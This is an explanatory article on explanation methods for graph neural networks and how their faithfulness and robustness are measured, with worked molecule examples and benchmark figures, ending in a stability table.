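# Robust explanations for graph neural networks, and whether they describe whole classes of graphs

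## What does an explanation of a graph neural network consist of?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. Molecules can be represented as graphs of atoms and bonds, and social networks and records of payments between accounts are also graphs, so GNNs are used in drug discovery and fraud detection. A trained GNN returns a prediction but does not show which parts of the input led to it. An *explainer* is a method that takes the GNN and one input and outputs the parts of that input responsible for the prediction, which for a molecule are usually a handful of bonds. A small change to the graph can change this explanation without changing the prediction. Even if an explanation of one graph is stable under such changes, it may not hold for other graphs that get the same label.

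### From a molecule to a prediction

An example molecule has six carbon atoms in a ring, one of which carries a nitro group (NO₂), a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens. Without the hydrogens, its graph has nine nodes and nine edges: six bonds around the ring, one from the ring to the nitrogen, and two from the nitrogen to the oxygens. Every node also has *features*, a list of numbers that here encodes only the element. Suppose a GNN predicts "mutagenic" (liable to cause mutations) for this molecule because of the nitro group.

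The GNN computes its prediction by *message passing*. Each node starts with its features as its vector. In each layer, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours and uses them to update its own. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write one layer as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\})\big)$$

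where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$ and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE is something like a sum or an average, and COMBINE is a function with learned weights. After one layer the nitrogen's vector depends on both oxygens. After two, so does the vector of the carbon next to it. In general, $k$ layers carry information $k$ steps. The carbon on the far side of the ring is five steps from the oxygens, so in a three-layer GNN (a common size in these experiments) its vector contains no trace of them.

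*Pooling* then merges the nine vectors into one, the graph's *embedding*, by summing, averaging or taking the maximum. A final classifier, often a single linear layer, turns the embedding into a probability for each class. Networks that label each node instead of the whole graph skip the pooling and apply the classifier to each node's vector.

By this point, information about the nitro group has spread into several node vectors, and pooling has combined them with the rest. The embedding therefore doesn't show which bonds were responsible, so explainers look for them in the input graph.

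### Learning an edge mask

An explanation is usually an *explanatory subgraph*, a small set of edges with their nodes. A graph with nine edges has only 512 subsets of edges, so one could try them all. But the molecules in one standard dataset have about 31 bonds on average, and 31 edges give about two billion subsets, which is too many to try. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) avoids this search by replacing the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a weight between 0 and 1. The set of weights is called the *edge mask*.

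The GNN itself stays frozen. The mask multiplies the adjacency matrix $A$ (the table of which nodes are joined), so messages along an edge with a low weight count for little. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to make the following small, in slightly simplified form:

$$-\log P(\text{mutagenic} \mid A \odot \sigma(M)) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \sigma(M_{ij})$$

Here $M$ holds one free number per edge, and $\sigma$ maps each to a weight between 0 and 1. The left-hand term is the prediction loss, which grows when the network no longer predicts "mutagenic" from the masked graph. The right-hand term is a size penalty, scaled by $\lambda$. Ying and colleagues also add a term that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. If the ring contributes little to the prediction, the size penalty drives its six weights down with almost no increase in prediction loss, while lowering the weights around the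 nitrogen increases that loss. The explanation then keeps the $k$ edges with the highest weights, which for $k=3$ should be the nitro group and the bond that attaches it.

Someone has to choose $k$, and on artificial data Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the known correct explanation. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) objected in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* that this leaks the answer into the test. They also found that cutting a graded mask down to a few edges can change the prediction. On one artificial dataset, the GNN gave 19% of GNNExplainer's final subgraphs a different label from the original input, even though the subgraphs are meant to explain the original prediction.

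GNNExplainer learns a mask from scratch for every graph. PGExplainer, introduced a year later in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), trains one small neural network on many graphs together. For each edge, this network takes the final GNN vectors of the two end nodes and returns a score. Training samples nearly binary edge weights from these scores and minimises much the same loss as GNNExplainer, summed over all the graphs. PGExplainer can then explain a new molecule in a single pass, without optimisation, and Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times.

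The two methods also differ in which explanations they can produce. GNNExplainer's mask has a separate parameter for each edge of the graph being explained. In graph classification, PGExplainer has to give the same score to any two edges whose end nodes have the same vectors, even if the edges are in different molecules. Luo and colleagues describe this as a global view of the GNN, which seems a bit generous, because the explanation for each molecule is still a subgraph of that molecule and doesn't describe mutagenic molecules in general. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) accordingly classes PGExplainer with the methods that explain single inputs.

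### GNNs that select first and predict afterwards

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer explain a GNN that has already been trained. A *self-interpretable* GNN has the explanation built in. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes this design as two modules, a detector that picks a subgraph and a classifier that predicts from it.

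A well-known example is GSAT, from Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. Its detector gives each edge a probability of being kept. On every training pass, GSAT randomly keeps or drops each edge according to that probability and predicts from what is left. The detector and classifier train together, under a penalty that pulls the probabilities towards a fixed prior, so an edge ends up with a probability near 1 only if dropping it at random would hurt the predictions. GSAT needs no $k$ during training, which Miao and colleagues consider an advantage because the relevant chemical groups vary in size. For poor solubility in water, they range from a single chlorine atom to a group of ten carbons and nine hydrogens.

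Even when the subgraph is selected first, the classifier may use information from outside it. Azzolin and colleagues note that the node features that reach the classifier may not be the original ones. If they come from an earlier round of message passing, the nitrogen's vector already contains information about the oxygens, and the classifier can use it even when the detector has dropped both nitrogen–oxygen bonds.

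### One graph, a whole class, or a change

All the explanations so far are *instance-level*, meaning that they concern the prediction on one graph or node. A *class-level* explanation is a pattern, set of patterns or rule that describes what leads the GNN to predict a given class across many graphs. Many papers call it "model-level" or "global". *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a distinctive subgraph pattern that commonly appears in the graphs with a given predicted class and that the GNN also assigns to that class when given the pattern alone. For example, "This GNN predicts 'mutagenic' when it gets a carbon ring with a nitro group" would be a class-level explanation, and one molecule is weak evidence for it. The molecules without nitro groups that the GNN also labels mutagenic would need another pattern.

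A *counterfactual* explanation is a small change to the graph, often the removal of some edges, that changes the prediction. In the example, removing the single bond between the ring and the nitrogen might be enough. The counterfactual may therefore be one edge while the explanatory subgraph has three, and the two can identify different parts of the graph as important. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) found in *GNNX-BENCH* that current counterfactual methods often change a molecule's graph in ways that break the rules of chemistry, so that it no longer represents a possible molecule.

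### Faithfulness, and a number for it

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it contains what the GNN used. There are two ways to test this. One can keep the explanation and throw away everything else (is it *sufficient* for the prediction?), or remove the explanation and keep everything else (was it *necessary*?). *Fidelity* is the measured change in the GNN's output. In the version that Yuan and colleagues give for predicted probabilities, averaged over many graphs in practice:

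- Fidelity− is the probability on the whole graph minus the probability on the explanation alone. Low is good.
- Fidelity+ is the probability on the whole graph minus the probability on the graph without the explanation. High is good.

Suppose the GNN gives our molecule a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic. With invented but plausible figures, three candidate explanations might score as follows.

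| Explanation | Edges | Explanation alone | Fidelity− | Explanation removed | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group and its bond to the ring | 3 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| The whole molecule | 9 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

One nitrogen–oxygen bond is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, because the other one supports the same prediction when the first is removed. The whole molecule scores better than the nitro group on both measures but explains nothing, so Yuan and colleagues also measure *sparsity*, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out (here 6/9 for the nitro group). They recommend comparing explainers only at equal sparsity.

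Their benchmark shows how much the two scores can differ for real explainers. On a dataset called BA-2Motifs, with every method marking 30% of the graph, keeping only PGExplainer's choice lowered the GNN's probability by 0.02, compared with 0.54 for a random choice. Removing PGExplainer's choice lowered it by 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a random choice. So its subgraphs were close to sufficient, but removing them had less effect than removing random parts. GNNExplainer did about the same as chance on both scores.

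Fidelity has other weaknesses. Published versions differ in what they delete or blank out, and Azzolin and colleagues proved that an explanation can score well on one and arbitrarily badly on another. They also showed that the usual necessity scores don't penalise explanations for including unnecessary edges. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, one common score barely moved (18 to 21, higher being better). Their replacement score, which deletes a fixed number of edges from the explanation regardless of its size, fell from 54 to 34. Miao and colleagues raise the more basic worry that a GNN trained on whole molecules may behave oddly on a fragment of four atoms, so a low score can result from the fragment being unusual rather than the explanation being bad.

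### The datasets, and what their motifs prove

Nobody knows for certain what a trained GNN uses to make its predictions, so much of the field tests explainers on data where a *motif*, a small pattern in the graph, determines the label. A good explainer should recover the motif. Many of these tests use the same few datasets.

**BA-2Motifs** is an artificial dataset. Each graph has a random base (a Barabási–Albert graph, in which a few nodes collect many of the edges) and one of two five-node motifs, which determines its class. Half the graphs have a "house", a square with a triangle on top, and the other half have a cycle. All nodes have identical features, so only the structure can distinguish the classes. Luo and colleagues, who built the dataset, give its size as 800 graphs in their text and 1,000 in their statistics.

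**MUTAG** and **Mutagenicity** are collections of real molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. MUTAG has 188 molecules and Mutagenicity has 4,337, but the GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers use the larger set and call it "MUTAG", so an experiment reported on "MUTAG" may have used either dataset. The accepted motifs for the mutagenic class are the nitro group and the amino group (NH₂). The harmless class has no accepted motif.

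**Tree-Grid** is a node task on a single graph, a binary tree with 80 three-by-three grids attached. The GNN predicts whether a node belongs to a grid. **Tree-Cycles** replaces the grids with six-node cycles. In **BA-Shapes**, 80 houses are attached to a random base, and the GNN predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside one.

The motif determines how a graph is labelled, but it may not explain a GNN's predictions, because the GNN may have learned something else that gives the same labels. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, point out that when several rationales lead to the right label, a GNN may use only one of them, or an entirely different one. In BA-2Motifs, for example, a house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, which creates a triangle. A GNN could classify every graph correctly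 by detecting that triangle and labelling all other graphs "cycle", and the cycle motif would then explain none of its predictions.

There is evidence that this happens. On BA-Shapes, Himmelhuber and colleagues fed a GNN parts of the house around a middle node. The GNN made the correct prediction about as confidently from the triangle alone or the square alone as from the full house. *GNNInterpreter*, a 2022 paper on a class-level explainer, reports a starker case, in which a GNN reached an accuracy of 0.9964 on a motif dataset. One class in the dataset consists of graphs containing a particular four-node motif, but the GNN also preferred that class for six of seven other motifs that belong outside it. Near-perfect accuracy on the test graphs did not ensure that the GNN's criterion was as strict as the planted one.

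Researchers disagree even about what the motif is in real molecules. When GNNExplainer marked the carbon ring along with the nitro and amino groups, Ying and colleagues considered this a success. Luo and colleagues considered marking the ring a mistake because carbon rings are common in both classes.

An explainer that correctly reports "triangle" therefore scores lower when the house is the ground truth, and one that reports the whole house may score higher than it should. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest first testing several candidate motifs on the trained GNN, then using the one that best yields the prediction as ground truth. More recently, *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) proposed a benchmark that assumes no ground truth, and noted that the field still lacks consistent evaluation practices.

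## What does it mean for an explanation to be robust?

Suppose an explainer marks the nitro group and its bond to the ring in the nine-edge molecule. A chemist then attaches one more carbon atom to the far side of the ring. The GNN still predicts "mutagenic", but the explainer marks three ring bonds instead. The *robustness* (or *stability*) of an explanation is the degree to which it stays the same under changes like this one.

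Write $E(G)$ for the explanation of the prediction on a graph $G$. The explanation is robust if

$$D\big(E(G),E(G')\big)\le\delta \quad\text{for every } G' \text{ with } d(G,G')\le\varepsilon \text{ and } \hat y(G')=\hat y(G)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the perturbed graph $G'$ is from the original, for example by counting added and deleted edges. $D$ measures how far apart the two explanations are, and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses nearly this definition for single nodes, with slight noise in a node's features and a small probability of rewiring its edges. It requires $\delta$ to be infinitesimally small. An explanation made of whole edges then can't change at all, so in practice people measure the change and compare explainers.

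The condition on the prediction is necessary because an explanation of "harmless" ought to differ from an explanation of "mutagenic". But it only requires the predicted class to stay the same, so the probability of "mutagenic" can still fall from 0.92 to 0.55.

### What varies between the two explanations

The definition doesn't specify how to choose $G'$. One option is to change the graph at random. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which introduces the counterfactual explainer *RCExplainer*, tests robustness by adding random noise to the node features and adding or deleting random edges, using only graphs for which the prediction stays the same. Averaging over many such graphs estimates how much an explanation changes under ordinary errors in the data.

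Another option is to search for the worst $G'$. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, give the example of a GNN that flags a malicious user in a social network. The user adds a few connections to ordinary people and still gets flagged, but the explainer now attributes the flag to those connections, so the ordinary people come under suspicion. An average over random edits could miss such harmful edits because they may be very rare.

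Li and colleagues put four conditions on the edits. The number of edits must stay within a budget, the graph's degree distribution must stay nearly the same, the prediction must stay correct, and the original explanatory edges must remain in the graph. Without the last condition the attack would be trivial, since the new explanation cannot contain a deleted edge. Random noise has the same problem. If it deletes one edge of a five-edge explanation, at least 20% of the explanation has to change, however good the explainer is. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) also searches for edits that preserve the prediction, but gives the attacker full access to the model. A *certified* explanation comes with a proof that no edit up to a stated size can reduce the overlap between the original and new explanations below a stated level.

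Robustness can also be tested without changing the graph. Kosan and colleagues run the same explainer from two random seeds on the same GNN and input, so any difference between the explanations comes from the explainer alone. This randomness also affects noise tests. In the RCExplainer experiments, GNNExplainer scored well below perfect even with no noise, because separate runs gave different explanations. A noise test therefore needs a zero-noise run as its baseline, to separate the effect of the perturbation from the explainer's own randomness.

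Kosan and colleagues also keep the input fixed and change the GNN's architecture, meaning the way it aggregates messages. Disagreement between explanations is harder to interpret here, because two GNNs can give the same labels for different reasons. If one detects the triangle in a house motif and the other detects the square, an explainer that reports different subgraphs for them is correct. Retraining the same architecture from a new seed raises the same difficulty.

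One can also feed the explanation from a self-interpretable GNN such as GSAT back in as a new input and have the GNN explain that. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) defines *self-consistency* by the distance between the edge masks from the two passes, for example the mean absolute difference. If the nitro group and its bond contain the evidence, the GNN should mark all three edges again when given only those. The paper reports that existing self-interpretable GNNs fail this test, though on data with human-annotated explanations mainly the unimportant edges change. Self-consistency differs from robustness to a small perturbation, because the second input lacks six of the molecule's nine edges. A detector that marks every edge would also be perfectly self-consistent.

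### Counting the difference

Take two explanations of five edges each that have three edges in common. Li, Pang and colleagues measure the share of the original explanatory edges that the new explanation has lost:

$$\frac{|E_S\setminus \tilde E_S|}{|E_S|}=\frac{2}{5}=40\%$$

They call this the "overlap ratio", which is confusing, since it is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for explanations with nothing in common. Kosan and colleagues use the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of edges the two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. This gives 3/7, or about 0.43, and a higher value is better.

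The *structural Hamming distance* counts the edges that appear in only one of two explanations, so replacing two edges gives a distance of 4. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and a longer successor, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), use it to compare repeated runs. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer's top six edges had an average distance of 4.39 between runs. If that figure counts both lost and gained edges, about 2.2 of the six edges changed from run to run.

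When both explanations have $k$ edges, any one of these three measures determines the other two. If $r$ is the share replaced, the Jaccard similarity is $(1-r)/(1+r)$ and the Hamming distance is $2kr$. This no longer holds when the sizes differ. For example, if the new explanation keeps all five old edges and adds five more, the share replaced is 0%, but the Jaccard similarity is only 0.5 and the Hamming distance is 5.

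The RCExplainer paper instead uses the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which treats the original top $k$ edges as the correct answer and measures how well the new edge weights recover them. It is the probability that a random edge from the original top $k$ now has a higher weight than a random edge from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC needs a weight for every edge, so the paper left out two explainers that don't provide weights.

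AUC depends on the whole ranking and on the size of the graph. The table compares the nine-edge molecule with a 31-edge molecule. In both, three of the original five edges stay in the top five, and the original five now rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 6th and 7th.

| Measure | 9 edges | 31 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Share replaced | 40% | 40% |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Structural Hamming distance | 4 | 4 |
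| AUC | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Share replaced if both explanations were random | 44% | 84% |

In the larger molecule, the AUC is 0.97 even though two of the top five edges have been replaced, because the molecule has 24 other edges that are easy to tell apart from the top five. In the small molecule, replacing 40% of the top five is hardly better than picking five edges at random each time. A stability figure therefore means little without the size of the graph and the result expected by chance.

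Agarwal and colleagues include random explainers as baselines. Every explanation keeps a quarter of the features or edges, and they measure the normalised difference between the masks before and after the perturbation. Two such masks chosen independently at random should differ in 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.375 of their entries. On a graph of credit-card customers, the random-edge baseline scored 0.376 and GNNExplainer 0.375.

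### Upper bounds for small changes

Agarwal and colleagues also proved bounds on how much the explanation can change for three explainers. For the first two, the explanation changes by at most $\gamma$ times the change in the input. A function with this property is *Lipschitz continuous*, and $\gamma$ is its *Lipschitz constant*. The usefulness of such a bound depends on what determines $\gamma$ and what counts as the input.

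**Gradients.** *VanillaGrad* explains a node's prediction by the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's features, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each feature would affect the result. For a GNN with one message-passing layer and a linear classifier, Agarwal and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\nabla_{x_u}=(y-\hat p)\,W_{c}^{\top}\;\sigma\Big(W_a x_u+W_n\sum_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}x_v\Big)\,W_a^{\top}$$

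where $y$ is the true label as a vector, $\hat p$ holds the predicted probabilities, and $W_c$ contains the classifier's weights. $W_a$ acts on the node's own features and $W_n$ on those of its neighbours. The function $\sigma$ squashes its input to between 0 and 1. They then derive

$$\|\nabla_{x_{u'}}-\nabla_{x_u}\|\le\gamma\,\|x_{u'}-x_u\|,\qquad \gamma=\|y-\hat p\|\,\|W_c^{\top}\|\,\|W_a\|\,\|W_a^{\top}\|$$

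The bound is loose for a GNN with large weights and tight when the predicted probabilities are close to the label. Each additional layer adds the size of its weight matrix as another factor in the bound.

The proof assumes that the predicted probabilities are identical before and after the perturbation, which is a stronger condition than an unchanged class. It also drops the sum over neighbours on the grounds that rewiring is rare. But a rare change can still be large, and that sum is the only part of the formula that depends on the edges.

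If an added edge leaves the node's own features unchanged, then $x_{u'}=x_u$ and the right-hand side is zero, so the bound would allow no change in the explanation. But the gradient can still change. For example, if all the weights are 1 and the node's feature and neighbour sum are both 0, the middle factor of the gradient is $\sigma(0)=0.50$. A new neighbour with feature 2 raises this factor to $\sigma(2)=0.88$, so with the probabilities held fixed, as in the proof, the gradient grows by about three quarters.

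Restoring the missing term would add something like $\|W_n x_w\|$ to the bound for a new neighbour $w$. Noise in a continuous feature can be arbitrarily small, and the bound shrinks with it, but an edge is either present or absent, so this extra term has a fixed size. If the GNN averages over neighbours instead of summing, a new neighbour contributes $1/(d+1)$ of the average at a node that had $d$ neighbours. That share is negligible for a celebrity in a social network, but it is a third for an atom that had two bonds. The features of a molecule's atoms usually can't change by small amounts either, since an atom is, for example, either carbon or nitrogen.

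**GraphMASK.** This explainer trains a small network to decide, for each edge in each layer, whether the GNN could do without the message along it. The network takes $q$, the joined vectors of the edge's two end nodes, and computes a score $z$. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

$$|z'-z|\le\gamma\,\|q'-q\|$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the product of the sizes of GraphMASK's two weight matrices and the Lipschitz constants of its activation function and its normalisation step. The normalisation divides by a standard deviation, so a small standard deviation makes $\gamma$ large. The GNN's weights affect the bound through $q$ rather than $\gamma$.

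Of the three bounds, only GraphMASK's concerns the importance of edges, but it doesn't bound the effect of adding or deleting one. An extra edge can change the end nodes' vectors in every layer after the input, and the theorem doesn't limit by how much. Even a small change in scores can change which edges are selected. If two edges score 0.51 and 0.50, changing one score by 0.02 can reverse their order, and a top-$k$ explanation may then swap one for the other.

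**GraphLIME.** Here the explanation is a set of importance values $\beta_k$, one for each node feature. GraphLIME fits them so that nodes with similar values of the important features get similar predictions. The bound is

$$\|\beta'_k-\beta_k\|\le\gamma\cdot\operatorname{tr}\Big(\big(\tfrac{1}{e^{\top}W^{-1}e}\big)^{-1}-I\Big)$$

where $e$ is a vector of ones, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $W$ contains the factors by which the noise changes the similarity between each pair of nodes. The constant $\gamma$ doesn't depend on the noise. It combines the part of the predictions' similarity matrix that other features leave unexplained with the inverse of the similarity matrix for feature $k$. That inverse becomes very large when neighbouring nodes have almost the same value of the feature.

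This bound seems to need a further restriction. With two nodes, $W$ has ones on the diagonal and some number $a$ off the diagonal, and the trace is $2(1-a)/(1+a)$. The bound is positive when noise pushes the two feature values apart, because $a$ is then smaller than 1. But if noise draws them together, $a$ is larger than 1 and the bound is negative for positive $\gamma$, which is impossible for a distance.

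On a graph of German bank customers, Agarwal and colleagues found no measured change that exceeded the bounds. This supports the formulas for the kind of noise they used, but it doesn't show that they hold for the chemist's extra atom.

### Stability without information

An explainer can be perfectly stable without using the GNN. For example, one that always marks the six ring bonds will give the same explanation despite the chemist's extra carbon, a new random seed or a new architecture. It scores 0% replaced and a Jaccard similarity of 1 every time. It would also give the same explanation for a GNN that detects nitro groups and for one with random weights.

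*Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training* (2021) cites work in which many common explanation methods picked up simple structures in the input that were unrelated to what the model had learned. That evidence comes from images, where people can notice such errors by looking at the highlighted pixels, but a highlighted subgraph is harder to judge by eye.

The same thing may happen on molecules. PGExplainer was about as robust to noise as RCExplainer on Mutagenicity, though not on the other two datasets in the graph-classification test. The RCExplainer paper attributes this to the many structures the molecules share, such as carbon rings, which PGExplainer's network can find despite the noise. But rings are common in both classes, so if PGExplainer is stable because it marks rings, its stability is poor evidence that it has found what makes the GNN predict "mutagenic".

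In *Probing GNN Explainers*, random edges did about as well as GNNExplainer on the paper's measure of *unfaithfulness* for the credit-card graph (0.020 against 0.021, where lower is better). The random explainer looked unstable only because it drew new edges each time. With a fixed seed, it would draw the same edges before and after a perturbation, and its instability would fall to about zero. It would then match GNNExplainer on unfaithfulness and easily beat it on instability, even though its explanations would contain no information about the model.

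### When should an explanation change?

A GNN may make the same prediction for different reasons after a graph changes. If the chemist adds an amino group to the nitro molecule, the GNN may still predict "mutagenic" but now rely on both groups. An explainer would then be right to add the amino group to its explanation, but the Jaccard similarity and the Hamming distance would count the addition as instability.

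Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, define robustness as how much an explanation changes under perturbations that are irrelevant to the mechanism behind the prediction. The paper introduces *GNN-MOExp*, an explainer that searches through small subgraphs for one that reproduces the prediction and contains a part whose removal changes the prediction a lot.

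Liu and colleagues illustrate the definition with a one-layer GNN that adds up the feature vectors of a node's neighbours. The score of class $y$ is the dot product of that sum with a weight vector $\theta_y$. A gradient-based explainer ranks each neighbour $j$ by the size of $\theta_y^{\top}h_j$, where $h_j$ is the neighbour's feature vector. The following numbers fit their example, with $\theta_y=(1,0)$:

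| Neighbour | Features before | Importance before | Features after | Importance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1.5) | 0 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| 4 | (0, −1.5) | 0 | (−1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Sum | (3, 0) | | (3, 0) | |

Neighbours 3 and 4 cancel out both before and after the rotation, so the GNN's output doesn't change. But a two-edge gradient explanation changes from neighbours 1 and 2 to neighbour 1 and either 3 or 4. GNN-MOExp keeps neighbours 1 and 2, because together they reproduce the full sum.

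It is debatable whether the rotation is irrelevant to the mechanism. After the rotation, neighbour 3 raises the score by 1.5 and neighbour 4 lowers it by 1.5, and deleting either edge alone would change the score for class $y$, which it would not have done before. The gradient reflects a real difference in how the GNN would respond. Applying the definition strictly requires already knowing the mechanism, which is what the explainer is supposed to find. The mechanism can be written down in small constructed cases like this one, but for a trained GNN on real molecules somebody has to guess which edits are irrelevant.

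Liu and colleagues pair robustness with a *sanity check*, which requires the explanation to change when the mechanism does. They tested GNN-MOExp by linking an extra node to the one being explained and, separately, by randomising the weights of the GNN's last layer, and measured the Jaccard distance (one minus the similarity) between the sets of nodes in the two explanations. In both tests the explanation changed more when the predicted class changed, as it should.

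When the class stayed the same, the explanation changed little under altered weights but changed more with an extra node. Liu and colleagues describe the change from the extra node as fewer than two edges on average. By default, however, their explanations have at most four nodes and no cycles, which limits them to three edges, so a change of nearly two would be large.

The explainer that always marks the ring fails the sanity check, since no change to the GNN affects it. Liu and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient. For example, an explainer could convert the GNN's weights into a random seed and use it to pick edges. Small edits to the graph would barely affect the choice, and new weights would change it completely, so the explainer would pass both the robustness test and the sanity check but still be worthless. These tests can rule out bad explainers, but only a test of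 faithfulness can show that the chosen edges affect the GNN's prediction.

The sanity check also conflicts with treating agreement across architectures as a strength. A GNN with a different architecture may well use a different mechanism, and then the explanation should change. High agreement is a strength only if separate evidence shows that the GNNs use the same part of the graph.

### Keeping the explanation fixed and watching the prediction

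"Robustness" has another meaning in this literature. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep the explanatory subgraph fixed, perturb the rest of the graph and check how the prediction changes, without generating a second explanation. If the explanation contains what the GNN used, changes elsewhere should have little effect on the prediction. They class their measure as one of faithfulness, not stability.

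Their initial definition is the smallest number of edge changes outside the explanation that flips the predicted class. A larger number means a better explanation. This is hard to compute, and for a very good explanation there may be no such set of changes. So they switch to an average over random perturbations:

$$\delta^*(G_s)=\mathbb E_{G'}\big[f(G')_c-f(G)_c\big]$$

Here $G_s$ is the explanation, $c$ is the class predicted for the original graph, and $f(\cdot)_c$ is the probability of that class. The closer $\delta^*$ is to zero, the better. If the explanation is the nitro group with its bond, random edits to the ring may barely affect the probability of "mutagenic". If the explanation is the ring, some edits will cut the nitro group's bonds and the probability will drop. The ring explainer therefore does badly on this test, even though it is perfectly stable.

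Fang and colleagues designed the measure to avoid the bare fragments that can make ordinary fidelity scores misleading. In one of their examples, a GNN labels a molecule mutagenic because of its amino group, but also labels a harmless carbon–chlorine fragment mutagenic when given only that fragment. Perturbing part of the graph keeps the input more natural, though they warn that adding or deleting even one edge can take a graph far from the original data.

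The full method, *OAR*, therefore gives less weight to unnatural graphs, which it identifies with a second neural network trained to reconstruct graphs from the dataset. A simplified version, *SimOAR*, omits that network and only limits the share of edges that may change. Training the second network took 93.7% of OAR's running time on a dataset of 70,000 graphs.

To test the measure, Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers on four datasets and compared each ranking with one based on how much of the accepted motif the explainers recovered. OAR ordered between 93% and 100% of the pairs of explainers the same way as motif recovery, and SimOAR between 80% and 93%. A conventional score that feeds the GNN only the explanation matched on between 33% and 73% of pairs, where 50% is chance. These results are encouraging, but the GNN may not use the accepted motif, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.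 The size of an explanation also affects its score, since an explanation that contains the whole molecule leaves nothing to perturb and so gets a perfect score.

An explanation can be robust in this sense and still be unstable. For example, a molecule may have two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic". If an explainer marks one group before a small edit and the other afterwards, its explanation changes completely. Yet the prediction holds if either group stays fixed while the rest of the molecule changes, so both explanations do well on Fang and colleagues' measure.

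## How much do explanations change under random noise and repeated runs, and why?

Kosan and colleagues ran the broadest set of stability tests on GNN explainers. They changed one thing at a time (the edges, the node features, the explainer's random seed or the GNN's architecture) and measured the Jaccard similarity between the explanations before and after. Noise affected every explainer they tested, though some much less than others.

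### Noise in the edges and features

Kosan and colleagues added edge noise by joining random pairs of nodes that had no edge between them. PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which train on many graphs, kept more of their original explanations than GNNExplainer and CF², which fit each graph separately. CF² looks for edges that are both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, while RCExplainer ran in a mode that looks only for sufficient ones. Explanations were less similar to the originals on IMDB-B, a dataset of dense networks that link actors who appeared in the same film. Its graphs average 97 edges, so there are many more small subsets to choose from. Adversarially chosen edge changes changed explanations more than random ones did.

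Feature noise altered between 10% and 50% of the nodes. In datasets with discrete features, each altered node got a random new feature, so a carbon atom might become a chlorine atom. In the Proteins dataset, which has continuous features, each feature moved by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. Explanations changed more as the share of altered nodes grew, and GNNExplainer again did worst.

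Some of the change in explanations may be correct. The benchmark's stability score does not require the prediction to stay the same, and a molecule with half its atoms replaced is a different molecule, so there is no reason to expect the old explanation to still apply.

The counterfactual explainers' far greater apparent stability is mostly an effect of the measure. On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer's counterfactuals had a similarity of 0.96 with 10% of the atoms altered and 0.93 with 50%. These figures measure the similarity of the graphs that remain after the counterfactual change, not of the edges removed. RCExplainer usually removes one edge, and a Mutagenicity molecule has about 31. If it removes a different edge the second time, the two remaining graphs still share 29 of 31 edges, a similarity of 0.94, so a score of 0.93 is about what it would get if its two explanations disagreed completely.

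On the smaller MUTAG dataset, RCExplainer found a counterfactual for 60% of the test molecules without noise, but for none of them when 10% of the atoms were altered. The similarity score can't measure this effect because there were no counterfactuals under noise to compare. The test set has only about 19 molecules, but that is still a large drop.

### New seeds and new architectures

Every explanation in these tests has ten edges. The table averages the benchmark's results over three pairs of seeds, and over three architectures that Kosan and colleagues compared with their default GNN. AIDS and NCI1 are two more molecule datasets. The "random" column roughly estimates how similar two independent random choices of ten edges would be in a graph of average size.

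| Dataset | Edges per graph | Random | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
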